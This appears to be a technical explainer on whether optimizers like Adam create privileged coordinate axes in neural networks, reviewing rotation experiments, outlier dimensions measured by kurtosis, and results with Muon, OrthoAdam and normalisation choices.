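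where $H$ is any matrix that depends only on $GG^{\top}$. Rotating the hidden axes leaves $GG^{\top}$ unchanged, because $(GQ)(GQ)^{\top} = GG^{\top}$. Since $H$ multiplies $G$ from the left, it recombines the gradient's rows in the same way for every column, and so for every hidden neuron. An equivariant rule has no way to give one neuron's weights a different treatment from a mixture of several neurons' weights.

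There is also a shortcut for optimizers that perform steepest descent under some norm, a measure of the size of a step. Among all steps of size at most 1, such an optimizer chooses the one with the largest dot product with the gradient. For the gradient (3, 4), measuring size by ordinary length gives (0.6, 0.8), while measuring it by the largest coordinate gives (1, 1). The permitted steps form a disc under the first norm and a square under the second, and only the disc looks the same after every rotation. Singh's norm test generalises this. If $\lVert MQ\rVert = \lVert M\rVert$ for every $M$ and every orthogonal $Q$, the optimizer is equivariant, provided it breaks ties equivariantly. The converse doesn't hold, because some equivariant rules don't correspond to any norm.

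Singh classifies the common optimizers as follows.

| Optimizer | How it treats the gradient | Equivariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | takes a fixed weighted sum of gradients | yes |
| Scalar-Adam | divides everything by one shared average | yes |
| Muon | sets all nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix to 1 | yes |
| Shampoo | multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients | yes |
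| Adam, RMSProp | divide each entry by its own running average | no |
| signSGD, Lion | keep only the sign of each entry | no |
| Adafactor | scales each entry using row and column averages of squared gradients | no |

Muon passes because rotations don't change singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. Shampoo passes because the matrix it applies on the hidden-neuron side rotates along with the axes. Weight decay is unaffected by rotations, so adding it doesn't change whether an optimizer passes.

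Applying the table to a real model requires knowing which optimizer trained which weights. In the usual Muon recipe, which Singh also follows, Adam trains a transformer's embeddings and output head. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so Adam could still single out the stream's axes in a model described as trained with Muon. Some versions of Shampoo take their step sizes from Adam, so they are not equivariant. A weight matrix in the middle of a network also connects two sets of axes, and an update rule can be equivariant for one set but not the other. For example, a rule with a separate step size for each row treats the columns alike but not the rows. Gradient descent and Muon are equivariant for both sets.

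### Nine optimizers on a matrix-recovery task

Singh tested whether the two groups also find different solutions. The task was to recover a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 measurements, each a random weighted sum of the matrix's 1,600 entries. Infinitely many matrices fit these measurements, so the optimizer determines which one training finds. Singh trained $UV^{\top}$ with 40 hidden neurons from a near-zero initialization until it fit the measurements almost exactly, then computed the relative error $\lVert UV^{\top} - X^*\rVert_F / \lVert X^*\rVert_F$ against the true matrix $X^*$. This error is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for a guess of all zeros.

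With the best learning rate for each optimizer and three seeds, the mean errors of the equivariant group were 0.000 for Muon, 0.131 for gradient descent, 0.201 for scalar-Adam and 0.286 for Shampoo. The other optimizers had higher mean errors: 0.425 for Lion, 0.445 for signum (signSGD with momentum), 0.527 for RMSProp, 0.543 for Adafactor and 0.573 for Adam. Every run in the equivariant group had a lower error than every run in the other group. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates.

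Equivariance doesn't fully explain this separation. In larger problems with twice as many training steps, signum recovered the matrix almost perfectly, even though signum depends on the axes. Shampoo, with an untuned damping constant, did worse than Adam at four of the five larger sizes. Singh also built an equivariant optimizer that reduced the error only to 0.61. Recovery depends partly on how quickly an optimizer grows small singular values relative to large ones. From a small initialization, gradient descent fits the largest directions first, which favours low-rank solutions. Singh's equivariant optimizer weakens that order.

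To separate these influences, Singh interpolated between Adam and scalar-Adam. The hybrid divides by

$$(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)^{p}\,(\bar s+\varepsilon)^{1-p},$$

where $\bar s$ is the root of the average of $\hat v$ over all weights. Setting $p = 1$ gives Adam and $p = 0$ gives scalar-Adam. As $p$ fell from 1 to 0, the error fell steadily, from 0.570 through 0.459, 0.348 and 0.260 to 0.201. But lowering $p$ changes two things at once, since it makes the step sizes more uniform and also reduces the dependence on the hidden axes. Singh therefore tried a version that shares one average within each row of $U$ and $V$. This makes the optimizer equivariant while still letting step sizes differ between rows, and its error was 0.461. Singh concludes that about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam comes from dependence on the axes. That share is rough, because the row-sharing version's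 error had a standard deviation of 0.106 over only three seeds, about as large as the improvement itself.

A more direct experiment kept the problem and the initial function fixed and changed only the hidden axes. Rotating the axes changed the matrix that Adam found by 33% on average, over twelve problems with four random rotations each. Reordering the axes and flipping signs moved the initial weights just as far, but changed the result only by rounding error. With gradient descent and scalar-Adam, none of these changes affected the matrix found. Yet the rotated runs of Adam were, on average, no better or worse at recovering the true matrix (the difference in error was −0.008 ± 0.017), so the original axes did not suit the task any better than the rotated ones. Singh points out that this is expected, because the random initial weights have no preferred direction and so no hidden basis can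 be best for Adam on average.

Taking smaller steps doesn't remove the difference between Adam and gradient descent, because Adam divides each gradient by its own typical size, which changes the direction of the path. Singh tested this on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, by hiding some of the entries and fitting the rest. On one scene, Indian Pines, at the lower of two sampling densities, cutting the learning rate from $3\times10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ reduced the difference between scalar-Adam's matrix and gradient descent's from 21.6% to 0.045%. For Adam, the difference fell only from 24.9% to 17.5%.

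### Twin transformers that start as the same function

Attention heads offer a cleaner test in a real architecture, because rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves every prediction unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both members of a pair initially computed the same function and received the same data in the same order, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys in each head. As a control, Singh also trained unrotated pairs in which random noise of size $10^{-7}$ was added to one member's weights. This control is essential because rounding errors can grow during training and make two runs diverge even under an equivariant optimizer.

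After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by about 0.4%, roughly 10,000 times as much as those of the noise pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ differed by 56%. Rotating a head doesn't change this product, so the two models had learned different attention patterns. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates gradients from samples of the data, and with scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the noise pairs. With Muon, the rotated pair separated late in training, but the noise pair separated just as much, which suggests numerical instability.

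The twins learned different things but performed almost equally well. On modular addition, their validation accuracies were within 0.0023 of each other. In a six-layer text model, the outputs of the twins trained with Adam differed by about 36%, but their validation losses were almost identical, at 1.579 and 1.585.

Singh found the same pattern with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a low-rank correction $BA$. Rotating the axes between $B$ and $A$ leaves $BA$ unchanged at the start, but the twins trained with Adam diverged at the first update. After fine-tuning on text, their corrections were 0.28 apart in relative distance, compared with 1.3 for runs from independent initial weights. In that experiment, the choice of axes affected the result much less than the seed did.

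### Which rotations make Adam slower

Singh's twins show dependence on the axes even when performance is unaffected. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) tested whether the standard axes help Adam train. At each step, they computed the gradient as usual, rotated it, passed it to Adam, rotated the resulting update back and applied it to the weights. This changed the axes the optimizer worked in but left the network and its activation functions the same. Full rotation matrices for millions of weights would be too large, so they approximated them with smaller rotations and reorderings.

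They compared four scopes of random rotation on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model and a 22-million-parameter Vision Transformer (ViT), an image classifier.

| Scope of the rotation | Weights that it mixes | Effect on Adam in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | those leading into the same neuron | no loss, and a slight gain for GPT-2 |
| Input-wise | those leaving the same neuron | some loss |
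| Layer-wise | all those in one layer | larger loss |
| Global | all those in the network | largest loss: training 16% slower for GPT-2 and 96% slower for ViT |

None of the rotations had much effect on ResNet-50, on which SGD often beats Adam. The large runs were too expensive to repeat with several seeds, so small differences, such as GPT-2's slight gain, are weak evidence.

The 96% slowdown does not by itself show that neurons are meaningful units, because a global rotation changes more than the axes within a layer. It also mixes attention weights with embedding weights, and early layers with late ones. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam's averages of squared gradients became more alike under global rotation, which reduces the variation in step size that Adam benefits from. Differences in gradient size between parts of the network would be enough to produce this effect, whatever the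 individual neurons represent.

The narrower rotations are more relevant to neurons, but the evidence from them is mixed. An output-wise rotation removes the distinction between a neuron's inputs. In a matrix that takes its input from the residual stream, those inputs are the stream's coordinates. Adam performed no worse under this rotation, which suggests that it gains little from adapting to each coordinate individually when training such a matrix. It performed worse under input-wise rotation, which suggests that it does gain something from keeping the weights into different neurons separate. But equal performance doesn't imply equal solutions, as Singh's twins show, so the network may have learned different features after an output-wise rotation even though training was no slower.

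The standard axes are also not the best for Adam. Zhang and colleagues took each layer's gradient matrix $G$, computed its singular value decomposition $G = USV^{\top}$ (with $U$ and $V$ orthogonal and $S$ diagonal), and ran Adam in axes where the gradient became $U^{\top}GV = S$. They updated these axes every 250 steps and trained GPT-2 faster than with the standard axes. If we treat (3, 4) from the worked example above as a one-row matrix, its singular value decomposition gives the axes in which it becomes (5, 0). For a larger matrix, an idealised Adam step in such axes sets every nonzero singular value to 1, which is what Muon does.

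Zhang and colleagues then looked for a property of the axes that predicts Adam's performance. A bound on the largest gradient entry, which some convergence proofs assume, improved under global rotation even though training got worse. A measure of the loss's curvature matched performance under the global and singular-value rotations but not the output-wise ones. The best indicator was how nearly equal the singular values of Adam's updates were. They were most equal in the singular-value axes and least equal after a global rotation, which matches the order of performance. This indicator describes the shape of whole weight updates and does not involve features on individual neurons, though its link to performance is a correlation without a proof.

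### Why dependence on the axes does not mean alignment with them

An optimizer that depends on the axes can push weights away from them, so the fact that Adam acts on each coordinate separately doesn't imply that it will tend to put features on coordinates. In the (3, 4) example, the gradient is larger along the second axis than the first, but Adam's step along (1, 1) is the same size along both.

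DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) prove in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* that this can happen throughout training. They study a two-layer ReLU network that classifies points in the plane. One class is a single cluster on the horizontal axis, and the other is two clusters on the opposite side, one above the axis and one below. The best boundary between the classes is bent. Vasudeva and colleagues had earlier shown that Adam learns a bent boundary on this task while gradient descent learns a straight one, which seemed to mean that Adam favours richer solutions.

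DePavia and colleagues rotated the data by $\pi/32$, or less than six degrees. This made the task no harder, because a network can compensate exactly by rotating its input weights. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. Adam's boundary became straight, and it was further from the best boundary than gradient descent's.

Their Theorem 3 explains the result for sign gradient descent, a simplified Adam with no memory of earlier steps. If the clusters are distinct enough for the given rotation, the gradient for hidden neuron $k$ has the same pair of signs at every step. The neuron's weights therefore move by

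$$\eta\,a_k\,(1,1)$$

each time, where $a_k$ is the neuron's fixed output weight, either 1 or −1. Their direction approaches $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ or its opposite, whatever the initial weights were. The rotation of $\pi/32$ falls outside the theorem's conditions, but the experiment produced the boundary that the theorem predicts, including when DePavia and colleagues trained the output weights and added biases.

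So the optimizer is extremely dependent on the input axes, yet every neuron ends up responding to a direction exactly halfway between them. The features don't follow the structure of the data either, since the boundary stays at $x_1 = -x_2$ for every rotation that the theorem covers. The result concerns the input axes in a two-dimensional toy problem, and doesn't establish how often Adam does this in large networks. But it is enough to show that a solution can change when we rotate the axes without its features lying along them.

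DePavia and colleagues removed the dependence by choosing the axes from the gradients themselves. They sampled gradients at random weight settings, averaged the products $gg^{\top}$ and ran Adam along the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. The learned boundary then rotated with the data and was bent at every angle. They also had to raise $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3. A large $\varepsilon$ on its own makes Adam more like gradient descent, because it dominates the denominator and Adam then divides every coordinate by nearly the same number. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the gradient (3, 4) gives a first step of about (0.029, 0.038), almost parallel to the gradient.

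Suppose the architecture lets us rotate a vector's axes freely, the initial weights have no preferred direction, and the optimizer is equivariant. Training is then equally likely to produce a given network or any of its rotated counterparts, so over many seeds, features can't favour the coordinate axes over any others. If any of the three conditions fails, features may align with the coordinate axes, but they won't necessarily. Kornblith and colleagues' argument for ignoring rotations relied on this kind of symmetry, so it doesn't carry over from gradient descent to Adam.

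For initial weights without a preferred direction, the possible sources of special axes are as follows.

| Vector | Gradient descent, or Muon for all weight matrices | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | activation function | activation function and optimizer |
| Queries and keys, without rotary position embedding | none | optimizer |
| Residual stream | none, apart from LayerNorm's small effect | optimizer, plus LayerNorm's small effect |

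MLP neurons may be meaningful even if the optimizer is equivariant, because the activation function still affects the gradients. In the residual stream, however, Adam is the main suspected cause if features or unusually large values follow the coordinates. Adam depends on the axes, so it could cause this pattern, but showing that it does requires experiments that change the optimizer or the axes, such as training transformers with SGD or with a rotated residual stream.

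## Finding the cause of special axes in the residual stream

No elementwise nonlinearity acts on a transformer's residual stream, so any special axes there probably come from training. Trained transformers do seem to have them. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues reported that certain coordinates of the stream in large language models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Engineers study these outlier dimensions, also called outlier channels or outlier features, because they interfere with quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers in fewer bits. If the 16 levels of a four-bit format must cover everything from −20 to 20, they are about 2.7 apart, and most ordinary values become indistinguishable. Much of the work on outlier dimensions tries to solve this problem, but the same experiments also test whether the Adam optimizer creates a privileged basis.

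### Measuring alignment with kurtosis

One can detect outliers by counting the values above some threshold, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on the residual stream, proposed kurtosis as a more general test. For one token's activation vector $x$, with $d$ coordinates and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\Big)^2}.$$

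A large sample of Gaussian numbers has a kurtosis of about 3, and heavier tails give a higher value. Some researchers report excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3.

The test relies on the fact that we can choose a random direction in $d$ dimensions by drawing $d$ independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the resulting vector to length 1. If the stream has no special axes, each feature should point in a random direction, so its coordinates should look like a Gaussian sample. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so the activation's coordinates should also look Gaussian, with a kurtosis of about 3 when averaged over many tokens.

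Suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, one equal to 20 and the rest drawn from a standard Gaussian. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore, which gives

$$\frac{(160{,}000+3\times 1{,}279)/1{,}280}{\big((400+1{,}279)/1{,}280\big)^2}\approx\frac{128}{1.72}\approx 74.$$

A random rotation spreads the outlier of 20 over all the coordinates, changing each by about $20/\sqrt{1280}\approx0.56$, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Because kurtosis uses fourth powers, one very large value raises it much more than several moderate ones do. If the outlier were 6 instead of 20, the kurtosis before the rotation would be only about 3.8.

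Kurtosis also depends on the width of the model. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) analyse the same kind of vector and find that if it has $d$ coordinates and an outlier of size $d$, its kurtosis is about $d-4$. A wider model can therefore have a higher kurtosis without more outlier dimensions.

A kurtosis well above 3 is evidence that the coordinate axes differ from random ones, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are the same. If every axis carried its own feature and the features' strengths were Gaussian, the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect many features to be sparse, and sparse features on the axes would raise the kurtosis.

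High kurtosis also gives little information about what the coordinates represent. In the example above, one coordinate produces the whole effect, and the other 1,279 could be arbitrary. If that one coordinate equaled 20 for every token, it would carry no information about the text. Real outlier dimensions are partly like this. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) tracked them through training and found that they emerge early, mostly in the inputs to layers that read the residual stream. Their values were shifted away from zero but did not seem to vary more than those of other coordinates.

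*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports the effect of removing such a coordinate from a trained transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. Setting the dominant coordinate to zero at the input to the attention layers raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model depended heavily on the coordinate having a large value but much less on how that value changed from token to token, so the coordinate acted more like a constant offset than a feature of the text.

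### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause by elimination, using a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. They counted an activation as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6. In a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier. Kurtosis was far above 3 across the layers, but a fixed random rotation of the same activations brought it almost exactly to 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the coordinate axes.

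Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, the only step in a standard transformer's forward pass that treats the stream's axes specially. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale, which singles out the axes. They trained a model without the subtraction and with one scale shared by all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) later found outliers with every type of normalisation they tried. Among the models that normalised the input to each layer, the one with no learned scales had the highest kurtosis.

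The second possible cause was rounding. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested that a model might put large and small features in different coordinates because rounding can erase a small feature that shares a coordinate with a very large one. In the common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048. But Elhage and colleagues' weight rotation, described earlier, mixed all the coordinates and barely changed the loss.

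That experiment tested only the finished model. Rounding might still affect the gradients during training, so the researchers also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer used the same rotation $R$, reading $Rx$ instead of the stream $x$ and applying $R^{\top}$ to its output before writing it back. In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original.

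| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the coordinates that the layers use |
|---|---|---|
| Original | far above 3 | the same coordinates |
| Shared rotation | about 3 | similar to the original |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly heavy tails, mainly in early layers |

The shared-rotation result is easier to interpret if we write $y = Rx$. With exact arithmetic, the model would train identically to an ordinary transformer, because its layers read from and write to $y$ in the same way and Adam makes the same updates. The only difference is that the running sum is stored, and rounded, in the coordinates of $x$. The outliers appeared in $y$ and not in $x$, so rounding in that sum could not have caused them. But the experiment can't distinguish Adam from other possible causes inside the layers, because they all still operate in the coordinates of $y$.

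The independent rotations provide better evidence about Adam. With gradient descent and Gaussian initial weights, they would also make no difference on average. But in the experiment they largely removed the outliers, so some part of training must depend on the axes. The result also suggests that outliers require the layers to share the same axes. With independent rotations, coordinate 17 of one layer corresponds to a mixture of all the coordinates of another, so the layers can't build up a large value in one coordinate.

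Elhage and colleagues attributed the special axes to Adam only provisionally. Adam was the strongest axis-dependent operation they had not ruled out, but they had not trained a model without it, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might also contribute. For instance, rounding inside the layers happens in the same coordinates as Adam's updates. The unchanged loss makes rounding an unlikely cause but doesn't rule it out.

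### Replacing Adam

A 2024 experiment tested whether the optimizer causes the special axes by training the same model with Adam and with SGD with momentum, which is equivariant. The model was a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of short, artificially generated children's stories. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *S2D* (2026) cites this kind of contrast between Adam and SGD as evidence that outliers are a preventable artefact of optimization.

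The result is strong evidence that Adam was necessary for the outliers in this model, but it falls short of showing "conclusively" that Adam causes outlier dimensions, as the experimenters claimed. Insufficient training can't explain why SGD produced none, because the SGD run was much longer and ended at the same loss. But the model was more than ten times smaller than Elhage and colleagues' and learned from a single, unusually simple dataset. The optimizers also differ in ways other than their treatment of the axes. Unlike SGD, Adam adapts its step sizes, and the two take very different routes to a given loss. A cleaner test would keep Adam's adaptive steps and change only the axes in which it computes them.

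Kaul and colleagues ran such a test with an optimizer they call OrthoAdam. Like Zhang and colleagues, they rotated Adam's axes with one fixed random rotation for each parameter array. They trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models on C4, a large collection of web text. Most of the models used a modified attention function, softmax-1. Ordinary softmax forces each head's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it then usually attends to the first token. Softmax-1 adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1.

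| Optimizer | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared scale | softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared scale | softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one shared scale | softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one shared scale | softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared scale | softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared scale | ordinary softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |
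| OrthoAdam | one scale per coordinate | softmax-1 | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Comparing Adam with OrthoAdam is fairer, because both adapt their steps and ran for the same length of training. With one shared scale and softmax-1, changing only the axes Adam used reduced the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely affected perplexity. Kaul and colleagues changed both the optimizer and the attention function in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Kurtosis for all tokens after the first fell from 351.9 to 3.0, and perplexity improved slightly, from 13.44 to 13.33.

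The last three rows of the table suggest that Adam is not the only cause of outliers. OrthoAdam did not prevent them in models with ordinary softmax, LayerNorm or a separate scale for each coordinate. Elhage and colleagues found that outliers persisted without LayerNorm, but this doesn't rule out LayerNorm as a cause, because another sufficient cause may have remained. Adam can produce outliers when the normalisation treats all axes alike, and axis-dependent normalisation can apparently produce them when Adam works in other axes. Preventing outliers may require removing both causes.

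He et al. tested SOAP, an optimizer that, like Shampoo, derives axes from the gradients, and then runs Adam in those axes. They measured outliers by calculating each coordinate's root-mean-square activation over many inputs, then taking the kurtosis of those $d$ numbers without subtracting their mean. The result is 1 when all coordinates are equally active and $d$ when only one is active, so it can't be compared directly with the figures above. In a standard 125-million-parameter model trained on books and Wikipedia, replacing AdamW (the usual version of Adam with weight decay) with SOAP reduced this measure from 61.4 to 5.1. Perplexity also improved, from 15.40 to 14.80, so the model did not need its outliers to perform well.

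### Muon and the problem of the embeddings

The largest experiment on the question used Muon. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They varied whether Adam or Muon trained the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token when it enters the stream), whether the normalisation had one scale for each coordinate or one shared scale, and whether a learned matrix, initially orthogonal, separated the embeddings from the stream.

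| Optimizer for most weights | Optimizer for embeddings | Normalisation scale | Extra matrix | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | no | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon | Muon | per coordinate | no | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon | Adam | shared | no | 66.69 | 11.2 |
| Muon | Adam | per coordinate | yes | 703.23 | 12.3 |
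| Muon | Adam | shared | yes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon had little effect on outliers while Adam still trained the embeddings. Switching the embeddings to Muon as well reduced excess kurtosis from 1,575 to 361. The embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so later layers can amplify any coordinate that Adam makes unusual. The remaining kurtosis is still very high, and its most likely source is the normalisation scales, which act on each coordinate separately, since sharing one scale across coordinates reduced kurtosis much further even with Adam on the embeddings. Park and colleagues do not report a model with both a shared scale and Muon on the embeddings, which would be the most direct test of whether an equivariant optimizer and axis-independent normalisation are enough by themselves to prevent outliers.

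The model with an excess kurtosis of 0.04 still used Adam to train its embeddings, but the extra matrix meant that Adam updated them in different coordinates from those of the residual stream. The random rotations in Elhage and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect. After training, the matrix can be multiplied into the embeddings, leaving an ordinary transformer.

Park and colleagues then trained the Adam model and the outlier-free model on a trillion tokens, and kurtosis stayed low throughout in the outlier-free model. The Adam model had a slightly higher average score over ten benchmarks, 45.9 against 44.4, but after quantization to four bits it scored 26.5 and the outlier-free model scored 35.7. Before quantization, removing outliers therefore reduced performance little or not at all at this scale, but one pair of long runs is too few to tell whether the small difference was due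 to chance.

These results matter for the many recent models whose developers say they used Muon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among them. Both this guide and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describe the usual recipe, in which Adam trains the embeddings. Without measuring the residual stream of such a model, we can't rule out special axes.

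Switching to Muon after pretraining seems to make less difference. In fine-tuning experiments, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower activation kurtosis with Muon on four tasks, lower kurtosis with Adam on two, and practically no difference on the other two. This is consistent with how equivariant optimizers work, since they have no tendency to align features with the coordinates or to undo an existing alignment.

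### Why the architecture also matters

Adam alone doesn't guarantee large outliers. He and colleagues designed a transformer without normalisation layers in its blocks. To compensate, they weakened each layer's contribution to the stream and controlled the attention scores separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version with AdamW on 6 billion tokens. Its kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 for a standard transformer with about the same loss. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) also reports much smaller activations after changes to the architecture, in models still trained with Adam in the usual way. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found outliers in the layer inputs of standard models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but not in models that scaled their weights and activations differently. It did not identify the mechanism.

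An identity from He and colleagues helps to explain how the architecture and the optimizer interact. Let $X$ hold the stream's activations, with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. If $K$ is their version of kurtosis, then

$$n^2d\,K+\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^{\top}X\big)_{ij}^2=\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\big(XX^{\top}\big)_{\alpha\beta}^2.$$

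The right-hand side depends only on the dot products between token vectors, so rotating the stream can't change it. It is large when the vectors of different tokens point in similar directions. The left-hand side splits the same total between kurtosis and correlations among the coordinates, and a rotation can change that split.

If two tokens in a stream with two coordinates both have the vector $(\sqrt2, 0)$, every dot product is 2 and the right-hand side is 16. Only the first coordinate is nonzero, so $K=2$, and the kurtosis term accounts for all 16. Rotating by 45 degrees turns both vectors into $(1, 1)$. The total is still 16, but now $K=1$, and the kurtosis term and the correlations contribute 8 each. The rotation removes the outlier dimension without changing how similar the tokens are.

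The evidence is easier to understand if we separate the size of the stream's dominant component from its direction. The architecture influences whether tokens share a large component. Anything that treats the coordinates separately can then influence whether that component lies along an axis. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues found that kurtosis and the average similarity between tokens peaked at about the same time, with kurtosis above 1,000 and similarity above 0.8. They suggest that extreme outliers come from combining normalisation before each layer with an optimizer that adapts each coordinate separately.

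Normalisation may also make large components useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that outliers serve to rescale the other activations. If one of 1,280 coordinates equals 1,000 and the others have a typical size of 1, the root-mean-square size of the vector is about 28, so normalisation makes the other coordinates about 28 times smaller. But this doesn't explain why the large component lies along a coordinate axis, because a component of the same length spread over all the coordinates would increase the vector's size by just as much.

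The softmax in attention likewise has access only to dot products between queries and keys, not to the stream's coordinates, so it could encourage a large component without determining its direction. Kaul and colleagues' longer runs only partly support this. In a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with ordinary softmax, changing from Adam to OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 for tokens after the first. For the first token, which receives most of the unneeded attention, kurtosis fell only from 514.9 to 446.4. In a model of the same size based on Meta's Llama 2, OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis for tokens after the first, from 170.0 to 169.5. Adding softmax-1 reduced it to 6.9.

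These models used one shared normalisation scale, so nothing in the forward pass favoured aligning a large component with a coordinate. Something in training must still have distinguished the coordinates from other directions, but the experiments do not establish what. Ordinary softmax also does not always bring the outliers back. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model still directed much of its attention to the first token, but without the extreme activations.

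### Why some rotations are harmless and others are costly

Elhage and colleagues' independent rotations did not affect the loss, but Zhang and colleagues slowed GPT-2's training by 16% when they applied Adam in a globally rotated parameter space. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also found that Adam performed significantly worse on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 after a random rotation of all its parameters. These results are compatible with Elhage and colleagues' result because the global rotations mix different weights than the independent rotations do.

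In the independent-rotations model, an MLP layer stores a reading matrix $W_I$ but applies $M = W_I R$ to the stream. Adam therefore adjusts $M$ in rotated axes, and the rotation mixes weights within each row of $M$, which holds the weights leading into one neuron. Zhang and colleagues call this an output-wise rotation and found that it did no harm. To write its output, the layer stores $W_O$ but applies $S^{\top}W_O$, where $S$ is the rotation for that write. This rotation is input-wise because it mixes weights within each column, which holds the weights leaving one neuron.

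Zhang and colleagues found that input-wise rotations slowed training somewhat, but they applied them to reading matrices too. In those matrices, an input-wise rotation mixes weights that belong to different MLP neurons, so Adam can no longer adapt its steps to each neuron separately. Layer-wise and global rotations also mix neurons, whereas Elhage and colleagues' rotations mixed only the coordinates of the stream. This supports the earlier suggestion that Adam gains more from distinguishing between neurons than between stream coordinates. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with rotations on only the stream side of each matrix would test this directly.

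The choice of measure may explain why OrthoAdam also appeared harmless. Zhang and colleagues measured how much longer a rotated run took to reach a given loss. But Kaul and colleagues compared final perplexities, in most cases after hundreds of thousands of steps. Loss falls slowly near the end of a long run, so a model that trains 16% more slowly can finish with almost the same perplexity.

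## Changing a layer's axes and seeing what breaks or follows

The linear maps around a transformer's residual stream can absorb a rotation. The intertwiner group shows that the maps around an elementwise nonlinearity can't do the same, but it doesn't show how much a rotation would reduce accuracy, or whether training places features on the axes where the nonlinearity acts. Researchers have studied both questions by rotating trained layers, moving or removing the nonlinearity's axes, and looking for recognisable features before and after a rotation.

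### Rotating a trained layer and retraining the rest

Godfrey and colleagues trained a Myrtle CNN, a small convolutional network with five layers and no residual connections, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The units of a convolutional layer are its channels, each of which applies one filter at every position in the image. After 50 epochs (passes through the data), they multiplied one layer's weights and biases by a matrix $A$, so that the ReLU received $A(Wx+b)$ instead of $Wx+b$. They then froze that layer and all earlier ones, trained the later layers for another 50 epochs, and called the drop in validation accuracy the rotation penalty.

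The experiment compared random rotations with matrices that reorder the channels and multiply each by a random positive number, a change that the layer after a ReLU can undo exactly. The second kind served as a control because it also gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on. Over ten trials, with a baseline accuracy of about 87%, random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than the control did. The later layers could adapt to reordered and rescaled inputs but could not make up for the ReLU's effect on rotated ones.

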